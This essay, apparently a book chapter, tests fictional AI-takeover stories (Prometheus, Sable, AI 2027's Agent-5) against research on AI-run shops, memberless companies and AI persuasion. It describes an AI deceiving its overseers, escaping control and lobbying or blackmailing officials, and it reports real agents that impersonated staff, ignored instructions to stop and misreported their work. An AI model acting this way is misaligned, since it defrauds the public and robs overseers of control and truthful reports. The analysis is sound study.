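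The last stage is technology. Prometheus writes research reports, and the Omegas give them to hired scientists, presenting them as the work of colleagues at other sites. Within two years the scientists are building better computers than anyone else has, and the Omegas keep these for Prometheus. Other inventions reach the public through start-ups: a battery from South Korea, a solar panel from Finland, a superconducting wire from Germany. The Omegas control all the start-ups through a series of intermediaries, thanks to what Tegmark calls "a crack team of lawyers".

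Prometheus floods the world's patent offices with inventions through proxies. But an American patent application must name a human inventor, and a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that an AI does not qualify. Someone would have to falsely swear that they had invented each one, and a competitor who discovered this could get the patent cancelled. The scientists who turned a report into a working product might fairly claim to be inventors, but only if they had contributed to the idea itself.

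Tegmark handles the stock market better. The start-ups stay private, using the excuse that shareholders would object to their spending on community projects. Staying private also avoids the rules that require large shareholders of listed American companies to identify themselves. Buying rivals is riskier, because American competition law requires the buyer in a large takeover to name its ultimate parent. The Omegas' lawyers would have to lie to the government repeatedly as the empire grew.

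### Stealing money and borrowing authority

The Omegas are people, so they can sign leases and open bank accounts. An AI acting alone has to find another way.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story of Sable, an AI that escapes the control of Galvanic, the fictional company that trained it. Sable gets money over the internet, partly by theft, and uses it to rent computers. It gets physical work done by paying, persuading or deceiving people, many of whom don't know they are working for an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as one illustration and say that nobody can predict the route a real AI would take.

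Theft raises starting money faster than work on Mechanical Turk and needs no customers, but the victims look for their money. It therefore suits an AI that needs a modest sum quickly better than one that intends to own a large part of the economy for years.

In William Hertling's novel *Avogadro Corp* (2011), an engineer named David Ryan leads a team building ELOPe, an email feature that rewords messages so that the recipient is more likely to agree. The company may cancel the project because it uses too many servers, so Ryan secretly gives ELOPe the goal of keeping the project alive. ELOPe starts changing messages and sending its own in other people's names. Managers hand over servers and contractors take on work, each believing that a colleague has asked for it. ELOPe doesn't need a front company because it uses Avogadro's money and the authority of Avogadro's managers.

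Criminals already make a lot of money this way. The FBI counted about $2.8 billion in reported losses in 2024 from frauds in which someone takes over or imitates a business email account. An AI has also done a small version of it unprompted. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona, an AI managing a café in Stockholm, wrote to alcohol-licensing officials under the names of human employees because it predicted that they would answer a person sooner. After staff told it to stop, it did it again under another employee's name.

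### AI-run businesses in practice

Mona is part of a series of trials by Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that puts AI systems in charge of real businesses. The series began with a small shop in Anthropic's office, made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad. In spring 2025 a version of the model Claude, which the staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shop.

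Claudius lost money. Anthropic reports that the AI passed up $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, told customers for a time to pay into an account it had made up, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Customers also talked it into discounts, and it was offering discount codes again within days of agreeing to abolish them.

A second phase went much better. The new version ran on later models, could always see what it had paid for an item, and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The experimenters also gave Claudius an AI boss, which helped less than checklists did. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The boss ran on the same model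 as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, and Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of it.

Claudius was still vulnerable to people who set out to cheat it. One employee nearly got it to sign a contract for onions that a 1958 American law forbids. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts how reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* talked the vending agent into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

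By June 2026, Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doubted that humans could run a vending machine much better than AI, according to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But the article also reports that when about 25 journalists at *Fortune* placed orders with an agent, it lost track of several and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. Petersson has a business interest in how well AI performs, since Andon Labs has opened its platform for AI-run companies to outside users.

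Shops that pay rent and wages have done worse. Andon Labs gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000 to open a store in San Francisco and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, commissioned a mural and hired staff. By September 2026 about $60,000 was left, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to an *SFGate* report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter found nobody else in the store on a sunny weekday afternoon.

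Mona started with $21,000. It set up the electricity and internet, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating, but then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, cites an Andon Labs employee's guess that the AI forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted into its working memory. The café sold about $5,700 of food and drink in its first month or so, and AP (2026) reported that less than $5,000 of the budget remained, though some of the money had been spent on setting up. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that the café was still making fewer than ten sales on most days in November.

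The trials closest to Tegmark's story give an AI some money and let it choose the business. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each had $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had never done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers and bombarded them with messages. Most of the models chose to spend the majority of their time asleep.

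Andon Labs ran a stricter version from November 30, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all fifteen had lost money after 77 hours. Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. One business, which offered same-day printing of funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

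Few human founders would make a profit in three days either, so the two short trials are weak evidence of what these models could do in a year. The shops are better evidence because they have run for months. Their agents can handle suppliers, permits and job interviews, but haven't found enough customers. On Mechanical Turk, customers already offer paid tasks, so working there is a more sensible first business for an AI than running a shop.

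An AI can pay for its own expansion only if it earns more than a dollar for each dollar it spends on computing, with enough left over for other costs. Prometheus earns more than $2. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents used about $2,800 of computing and earned nothing, and on many days Mona's computing costs at least as much as the café takes in. Cheaper computing would improve this ratio even if the models became no better at business. Prometheus is also far more capable than any of these models, so their losses don't refute Tegmark. They are stronger evidence against a story in which an AI near the present level has to earn its first money honestly.

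### The people behind the AI managers

The trials also depend on people more than the phrase "AI-run" suggests. Luna and Mona advertise jobs, interview applicants and choose whom to hire, so an AI can recruit workers. But Andon Labs legally employs the workers in Luna's store. It also signed the lease, and its staff still approve significant purchases, as Moneywise reports.

Luna's first dismissal followed the same pattern. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that an employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. After Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and reconsider, Luna recommended letting the worker go, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision.

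The Omegas' cover works only if thousands of invoices, contracts and biographies stay consistent for years. Claudius once claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' fictional address, and Luna gave false accounts of what it had done in the store, according to a summary in the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026). These agents could deceive someone briefly, but none has shown that it can keep a false story consistent for months.

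### Companies with no human members

All these businesses have a human company behind them. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued that American law may not require one. Bayern's *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) concerns the limited liability company, or LLC, a form of business whose owners are its "members" and write most of its internal rules themselves. The method has four steps:

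1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company.
3. The agreement commits the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
4. The person resigns, which leaves the company with no members.

The software would still not be a legal person, but the company would be, so the company could own property, make contracts and sue. No human would have the right to overrule the software.

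Step 4 is the weak one because, under the model law that many states have copied, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can replace. If a court disagreed, the founder could set up two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both. Each LLC would still have a member, but no human would be a member of either.

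Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), rejects Bayern's reading of the statutes. He argues that legislatures wrote these laws for businesses that people own, so a judge would have good reason to refuse to recognise the arrangement. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), thinks Bayern is right and finds the result alarming, because such a company could commit crimes and have no human owner to punish. LoPucki also doubts that states would close the gap, since they compete for the fees that new companies bring. No court appears to have ruled on such a company.

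Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have since passed laws that stop the state from treating an AI as a legal person. But Bayern's method doesn't need the AI to be a legal person, because the LLC is one. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would address the problem more directly by barring AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager.

### Finding the beneficial owner

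A company without members would also struggle to open a bank account. Since 2018, American banks have had to identify the beneficial owners of a company that opens an account, meaning the people who control it or profit from it, whatever name is on the register. They must identify everyone who owns at least 25% of the company and, even if nobody owns that much, one person with significant responsibility for running it. A memberless LLC would therefore still have to give the bank a human name.

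An AI could avoid banks by using cryptocurrency, which a person or program can hold without showing identification. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a Twitter account, and its holdings later became worth far more because of a joke currency it promoted. But its creator, Andy Ayrey, kept control of the project. An AI with its own wallet could pay for some online services, but to run a payroll or buy a television network it would need a bank account or somebody who had one.

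The Omegas don't have this problem, since they can supply as many human names as they like. They need nominees, people who appear as owners or directors on someone else's behalf, and agents who will register companies with few questions. Such agents are easy to find. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to company-formation firms in 182 countries. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% did not ask for any.

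Governments responded to this sort of secrecy with registers of beneficial owners. The United States passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 and began collecting reports in 2024. The Treasury expected about 32 million companies to file. In March 2025 it exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to file, and they no longer had to report American owners. An American group like the Omegas could therefore own a chain of American shell companies without reporting any of them to the federal register, although the banks' own checks stayed in place.

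Hiding ownership is harder in Europe. Britain has had a public register of company owners since 2016, requires every company to have at least one human director, and in November 2025 began making directors and owners prove their identity. The European Union's highest court struck down general public access to the member states' registers in 2022, but authorities, banks, and journalists with a legitimate interest can still use them. A group operating worldwide would have to comply with the strictest of these systems wherever it did business there, or give false information.

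Ownership registers match companies to people, so they are better at exposing a hidden human than a hidden AI. If the Omegas list a nominee as a company's owner, the entry is false, and an investigator who traces the money may be able to prove it. But if a woman really owns a company, keeps its profits and does whatever her AI recommends, her entry is true, and the form doesn't cover how she makes her decisions.

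## Changing public opinion through owned media

The Omegas get rich and stay hidden through their companies, but they use news to influence how people vote. Within a year of opening their streaming site, they add news channels all over the world. About two years after Prometheus starts up, they begin using these channels to change people's opinions.

### The Omegas' news channels

The channels are free and carry no advertising, so they earn nothing. The Omegas call them a public service and pay for them with the profits from entertainment. They hire good journalists at high salaries and pay anyone who sends in a newsworthy story. In the Nautilus text, many stories credited to these citizen journalists really come from Prometheus, which finds them by monitoring the internet in real time. (Since Prometheus is kept offline, the Omegas must presumably carry the data in.)

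The budget is believable, since the BBC World Service, which broadcasts in about 40 languages, costs roughly $500 million a year, and the Omegas' site takes in that much in five days. Competing broadcasters can't charge for something the Omegas give away, and many of them sell their news channels to groups the Omegas secretly control.

In the first phase, the Omegas only want people to trust them. Their reporters cover local news thoroughly and expose real scandals. In a politically divided country, they start one channel for each faction, with owners who appear unconnected. Where they can, they use intermediaries to buy the channel a faction already watches, then remove the advertisements and gradually introduce their own programmes. In countries with censorship, they do what the government asks, and Prometheus advises them which politicians they must flatter and which they can safely expose.

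The second phase is persuasion. Each channel still criticises its audience's opponents, but more mildly, with fewer personal attacks and more discussion of money and power. Films and documentaries dramatise nuclear war, and the news covers studies on how to prevent it. Scientific organisations that have received large donations from new technology companies fund these studies.

The Omegas also sell or give away online courses, and develop what Tegmark calls "persuasion sequences" from them. Each video in a sequence has to change the viewer's mind a little and make them want to watch another, on a related subject where their views are likely to shift further. If 80% of viewers go on from each video to the next, only 13% of those who start a sequence of ten will reach the last one, compared with 63% if 95% go on each time.

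To calm a conflict between two countries, the Omegas release documentaries in both that give a more balanced history of it. News reports explain who profits from the hostility, and popular shows in each country start to include likeable characters from the other. Support then grows for a political programme whose hidden purpose is to weaken national governments.

### A newsman and a filter

Laurent Michaelmas, the hero of Budrys's novel, is a freelance reporter who owns no channels but has the trust of viewers and politicians. His AI, Domino, has access to the world's telephone and computer networks. When an American astronaut whom everyone believed dead turns up alive in a Swiss sanatorium, his story threatens to set the United States and the Soviet Union against each other, and Michaelmas flies in to cover it. As a reporter, he can ask questions without raising suspicion, while Domino searches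 records that no other reporter can reach.

Michaelmas therefore needs far less than the Omegas do, because he doesn't have to win over an electorate. He deals with one dangerous story at a time and usually hears about it first. But he can't build lasting support for a programme this way, and his method depends entirely on his own reputation.

In *Metal Gear Solid 2: Sons of Liberty* (2001), a video game directed by Hideo Kojima, a secret group called the Patriots has built an AI, GW, to control the flow of digital information by filtering it. Towards the end, the AI explains the plan to Raiden, the player's character. It argues that people now store every rumour and triviality and retreat into groups that each keep their own version of the truth, so something must decide which information survives. Raiden has already experienced this kind of control, having taken orders over the radio from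 a colonel who turns out to be a product of the AI.

These stories treat as one several things that researchers measure separately. An AI might be able to change someone's mind in a conversation but be unable to do it unnoticed over several months. Even if it could do both, owning television channels might not be enough to decide elections.

### Changing a mind in conversation

There is very good evidence that AI can persuade people in conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., *Science*, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The most effective instruction was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared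 with 8.3 when models were simply told to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point.

That last result makes the Omegas' courses, which Prometheus customises for each student, look less promising as tools of persuasion. In the same study, conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than a 200-word message that participants read, which implies that the message moved people by about 7 points. The Omegas' videos are also one-way messages, so the 7-point figure is the better guide to how far they could move people.

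Choices between candidates are harder to shift than opinions on issues. In the other large study of 2025, published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that support for the candidate the AI supported rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. They put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

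Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with elite debaters and professional canvassers. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash prizes, but AI shifted participants' opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. It beat the canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised donations by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

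AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write each message of about 54 words, while AI produced nearly 300 words almost at once. When the researchers limited AI to a debater's speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones, which helps anyone who wants to mislead people. The Omegas may not need to mislead anyone, because their channels have the money to find many true stories and can choose which ones to run.

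Five to ten months later, AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations had disappeared.

These participants were also paid for their attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for effects in the 2026 American midterm elections and finds none. Citing CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, Tadepalli says that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its chatbots. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, or two to three of every thousand voters targeted.

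Tadepalli adds that Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about persuasion in conversation, because advertisements are not conversations and polls can be wrong for many reasons.

The Omegas spend their first year making programmes that people choose to watch, which is a good answer to the problem of attention. Tadepalli explicitly leaves aside an AI that controls a platform and its recommendations, and the Omegas' position is much closer to that than to sending campaign text messages.

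### Persuading people without their noticing

The Omegas' second phase depends on people not recognising it as persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a version of such hidden persuasion on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They assigned some participants to a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without disclosing that it was trying to persuade them. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and a third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

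Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. (The 21 is not directly comparable with the 10 or so points in the earlier studies, which measured average movement on a 100-point scale.)

This counts against Tegmark's gentle push. The chatbot had two months with each user and could answer their questions, which a television channel cannot do, yet it had very little effect.

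*Just the Facts* (2026) suggests that hiding an AI's intent to persuade doesn't make it less persuasive. The paper studied conversations in which AI argued people out of conspiracy theories. Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, and an AI that provided relevant facts without being told to persuade did about as well. Persuasion without facts or reasoned argument was much weaker. If politics works the same way, the hidden chatbot probably failed because it had too few chances to make its case. It had to wait for users to bring up the policy, and most people don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often.

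Hidden influence can be strong when someone asks for advice on a decision. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people rate four options, such as fitness trackers, before and after talking to an AI adviser. Some advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), preferences for the worse options rose by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. More than three quarters of the people who got bad advice still called the adviser helpful.

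Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, found something similar with shopping. They secretly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored and let people choose a free book from it. Nearly three times as many people chose a sponsored book when a chatbot promoted those books as when they used a search engine.

But few people have a settled opinion about a fitness tracker they have just heard of. The Omegas set out to change opinions that are harder to shift, such as a voter's thirty-year dislike of a neighbouring country. They might do better on new issues, before people have taken sides.

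The Omegas also have years rather than weeks, so the total effect of a weak push depends on how quickly each gain fades. Two years contain 13 periods of eight weeks, so if each period added 1 point and nothing faded, opinion would move by 13 points. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study found that people kept roughly 40% of the effect after a month. At that rate, the total would level off at about 1.2 points. The 2026 study found slower fading, with about 14% left after ten months. If the effect faded at a steady rate over those months, the total would level off at about 3 points. Both studies measured the effects of single conversations, and the effects of a channel that people watch every evening may fade more slowly.

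An even bigger difference is that the Omegas control the news, because a news editor can choose which subject to lead with, while a chatbot has to wait for a user to mention it. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White tested this power in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017). They recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets and had a few at a time publish stories on the same subject in randomly chosen weeks. Over the week, the extra discussion of that subject on Twitter came to about 63% of a normal day's volume. If a few small outlets can do that, the owner of the world's most trusted channels could probably make nuclear war a leading subject in most countries.

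A channel can also influence opinion by leaving things out. In September 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN instead for a month. The viewers learned about events that Fox had hardly covered, and some of their opinions on COVID-19 and Donald Trump changed. Most of the changes faded once the payments stopped and they went back to Fox.

The evidence on filtering social media, which is closer to the plot of *Metal Gear Solid 2*, is mixed. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) showed Facebook and Instagram users posts in date order for three months instead of the platforms' selection. People saw quite different posts, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

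A narrower filter had more effect. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, moved hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users of X. After ten days, feelings towards the other party had shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer when users saw less hostility. This is good evidence for the mildest part of the Omegas' plan, in which the channels make political arguments less bitter, but reducing bitterness is different from persuading people to vote for a particular party.

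The experiment by Velez and colleagues is therefore evidence against the version of the story in which people slowly change sides because of hints they never notice. But it tested only one issue and one chatbot for eight weeks, while the rest of the country's news carried on as usual. Nobody has run an experiment in which one owner controls most of the news for two years, and no ethics committee would approve one.

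### What real owners have achieved

Researchers can't randomly assign television networks to towns, so they look for places where chance or geography decided who could watch. Cable companies added Fox News at different times after its launch in 1996, often for reasons that had little to do with local politics. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared how about 9,000 towns voted in the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000. The Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had received Fox News than in towns that hadn't.

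Only some of the people in those towns watched the channel, so its effect on viewers was larger. DellaVigna and Kaplan calculate a persuasion rate, the share of viewers who changed their vote out of those who were not going to vote Republican anyway:

persuasion rate = rise in vote share ÷ (rise in audience × share not already voting that way)

Suppose a channel raises a party's vote by 0.5 points in towns where it attracts 5% of adults, half of whom would have voted for the party anyway. It has persuaded 20% of the other half (0.5 ÷ (5 × 0.5)). If it attracts 15% of adults instead, the same gain means a persuasion rate of only 7%. DellaVigna and Kaplan's estimates range from 3% to 28%, mainly because it is hard to say who counts as a viewer.

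The effect seems to have grown with the audience. In *Bias in Cable News* (2017), Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu used the fact that people watch a channel more when it has a low number on their cable box. They estimated that an extra two and a half minutes of Fox News a week raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points. Their model implies that without Fox News the Republican share would have been about half a point lower in 2000 and more than six points lower in 2008. The second number depends much more on the model's assumptions than the first, but it suggests that several years of steady exposure can have a much larger effect than eight weeks.

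Sinclair Broadcast Group, a conservative American company, resembles the Omegas more than Fox News does, because it buys local stations that people already watch, whereas Fox News was a new channel with open sympathies. Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain, in *Local News and National Politics* (2019), compared stations that Sinclair bought in 2017 with others in the same cities. The purchased stations gave about a quarter more time to national politics, mostly by cutting coverage of local politics, and their coverage moved to the right. They lost only a few viewers. Antonela Miho, in *Small Screen, Big Echo?*, estimated that Sinclair's stations raised the Republican presidential vote in their areas by about 2.5 points in 2012 and by about twice that in 2016 and 2020.

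Silvio Berlusconi's television company, Mediaset, started with entertainment, as the Omegas do. In the early 1980s its signal reached some Italian towns years before others, and its channels showed films, soap operas and quiz shows but no news. Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei, in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), found that Berlusconi's new party got almost 1 percentage point more of the vote in 1994 in the towns that had received the channels early, and that the difference lasted for five elections. They attribute it to people who grew up with the channels becoming less interested in public life and more open to simple slogans. The Omegas' viewers get gripping stories and excellent courses, so they might be affected quite differently.

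Between 2008 and 2012, Italy's regions switched from analogue to digital television on different dates, and the number of free channels grew about tenfold. Before the switch, most viewers had little to choose from beyond Berlusconi's own channels and a state broadcaster that his government could influence. *Telecracy* (2015), by Guglielmo Barone, Francesco D'Acunto and Gaia Narciso, estimates that the switch cut the vote for his coalition by between 5.5 and 7.5 percentage points, which gives an idea of how many votes control over most of the available channels can bring. Yet Berlusconi lost the 2006 general election even with his own channels and influence over the state broadcaster, by about 25,000 votes out of 38 million in the lower house.

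The best match for the Omegas' two phases is a set of British newspapers. *The Sun* had supported the Conservatives for years and was trusted by many of its readers when it switched to Labour in 1997. A few other papers also changed sides. In *Exploiting a Rare Communication Shift to Document the Persuasive Power of the News Media* (2009), Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz followed the same voters from 1992 to 1997 and estimated that the papers persuaded between 10% and 25% of their readers to vote Labour. The change was not gentle, though, since *The Sun* announced its new allegiance on its front page.

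An outlet that moves away from its audience can also lose it. In November 2020 Fox News was the first network to project that Joe Biden would win Arizona, and many angry viewers turned to a smaller rival, Newsmax. Messages disclosed in a later lawsuit show how much this worried Fox's presenters and executives. The Omegas are better protected, because a viewer who leaves one of their channels may well end up on another. But if channels for opposing factions all become milder at once, people may suspect a common owner. In Tegmark's tale, some observers notice the push towards the centre even before the second phase begins.

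Suspicion might reduce the Omegas' influence less than one would expect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held with an AI that corrected it. Some first read a short warning that the AI was biased against their party. The warning reduced the correction's effect by 28%, so most of the effect remained. But a viewer who found out that a television channel had hidden its owner for years would probably react more strongly.

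### What one point does

Suppose a million people vote in an election between two candidates, A and B, and a media campaign persuades 1% of them, or 10,000 people, to switch from B to A. Each switch takes one vote from B and gives one to A, so the gap changes by 20,000 votes.

| | A's votes before | A's votes after | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close election | 496,000 | 506,000 | A loses by 8,000 | A wins by 12,000 |
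| Lopsided election | 400,000 | 410,000 | A loses by 200,000 | A loses by 180,000 |

Close elections are common enough for this to matter. In 2020 Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania by less than 1.2 points each, so a one-point shift to Donald Trump in every state would have made him president. Trump won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania by even less in 2016, and a one-point shift to Hillary Clinton would have elected her. But in Britain in 1997, Labour beat the Conservatives by more than 12 points and would have won without *The Sun*'s support.

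It would also be cheap. Simon cites an estimate that AI can persuade a voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching them, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning. At that price, the 10,000 votes in the close election would cost $480,000 to $750,000, which is roughly what the Omegas' site earns in ten minutes.

However, Velez and colleagues measured a 1-point change in opinion on a policy, and people don't usually change their vote over one policy. If one in ten of those who changed their minds also changed their vote, the campaign would gain 1,000 votes instead of 10,000, and A would lose the close election by 6,000.

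A hidden owner who can shift the vote by one point could therefore decide some close elections, but couldn't choose which ones will be close. The Omegas need much more, because their candidates win by landslides in one country after another. A party would have to gain 20 points to go from 40% of the vote to 60%, and the largest estimate from Italy's switch to digital television is 7.5 points. Tegmark attributes the landslides to more than the news channels. By the time people vote, the Omegas' companies have given many of them jobs, schools and health care, and most voters say their lives are getting better.

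## Guiding governments as a trusted adviser

The Omegas spend years, and a good deal of their income, getting their preferred candidates elected. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 instead starts with people who already hold office. It speaks first to a committee of ten, in November 2027. By mid-2028, the American government accepts almost everything it recommends.

### From one committee to a government

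The White House sets up the Oversight Committee in October 2027, after a leaked memo makes the suspicions about Agent-4 public. Formally, the committee is an amendment to the government's existing contract with OpenBrain, and several government employees sit on it alongside the company's leaders. Some of OpenBrain's researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. After the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, OpenBrain retrains the model a little, the warning signs disappear, and the company's leaders conclude that they have dealt with the problem.

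Agent-4 then designs Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain puts 400,000 copies to work inside the company. They can read its internal messages, so they can tell what would alarm or reassure the committee, and they make sure it sees only reassuring evidence. They also show what Agent-5 could do with more freedom: run power plants and data centres better, invent profitable products, lobby the government on OpenBrain's behalf, and help the military with weapons and untraceable cyberattacks on China. The committee is delighted and grants that freedom. OpenBrain's monitoring system stays in place but fails to stop any of this.

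China, now three months behind, offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. Most Americans want their government to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he should stop while he is winning. He nods, and AI development continues.

In December the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders get access to Agent-5. They talk to it by video, most of them for hours every day, and find it more useful than any employee they have had. Within months, losing it would feel like working without a laptop and being abandoned by a best friend. A few people refuse to use it. In a footnote, *AI 2027* explains that colleagues call them Luddites or dinosaurs and that rivals who use Agent-5 outcompete them.

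Agent-5 uses its position as an adviser to play down arguments for anything that would go against its interests. It also brokers favours, for example by mentioning to one official that a certain senator wants something and might support the official's plans in return. It mostly follows the rules, and would blackmail a stubborn official only if it were extremely sure of not being caught. It could perhaps launch an open coup, but it prefers to wait because people could probably still switch it off.

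By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions and almost always gets it. It convinces the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and promises a defence within a few months. The generals have been uneasy about taking humans out of the loop, but they now agree to it. The Chinese AIs, which have made a deal with Agent-5, make the same argument in Beijing. Both countries create special economic zones where AI does the planning and much of the usual regulation doesn't apply.

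### What a lobbyist could do

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 does ordinary office politics and lobbying, and does them very well. Kokotajlo and his co-authors explain in a note that they left out feats such as typing a message that makes a typical person betray their country, because they aren't sure that even a superintelligence could do that. They add that the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics, strategy and charisma as a typical corporate lobbyist.

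The claim is narrower than it sounds because it excludes only Agent-5's political talent. Agent-5 still has its other advantages, including giving better advice than anyone else and giving it sooner, which no typical lobbyist can do.

Typical lobbyists also lose often. Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that about 60% of campaigns failed to change policy. If Agent-5 had to win six separate decisions, it would win all six about 0.4% of the time with a 40% chance of winning each, and 53% of the time with a 90% chance. These estimates are too low, since a lobbyist can ask again and one success makes the next more likely. Still, the plot needs an adviser who wins much more often than lobbyists do, and the reasons for winning differ from step to step.

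| Step in the story | Would a typical lobbyist's skill be enough? |
|---|---|
| The committee gives Agent-5 more freedom | Probably, with such an impressive product to show |
| The President refuses a treaty | Yes; OpenBrain's leaders persuade him themselves |
| Officials trade favours through Agent-5 | Partly; no lobbyist is a confidential aide to both sides |
| Officials consult it for hours every day | No; it has to be more useful than their own staff |
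| Generals take humans out of the loop | Only if nobody can check what it tells them about China |
| Officials accept almost every recommendation | No; it has to be very hard to replace or check |

The two decisions of November 2027 are the most believable. Baumgartner and colleagues found that defending an existing policy is much easier than changing it, and by then the existing policy is to race. The committee decided months earlier that things were probably fine, and nothing bad has happened since.

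Trading favours takes no unusual charm either, but Agent-5 has an advantage over any law firm in Washington because it advises the official and the senator at the same time. Copies that handle secrets run on separate, secure computers, but Agent-5 has built in hidden ways for them to pass on anything important. It may already have discussed with the senator what she would accept, while a human lobbyist would have to guess.

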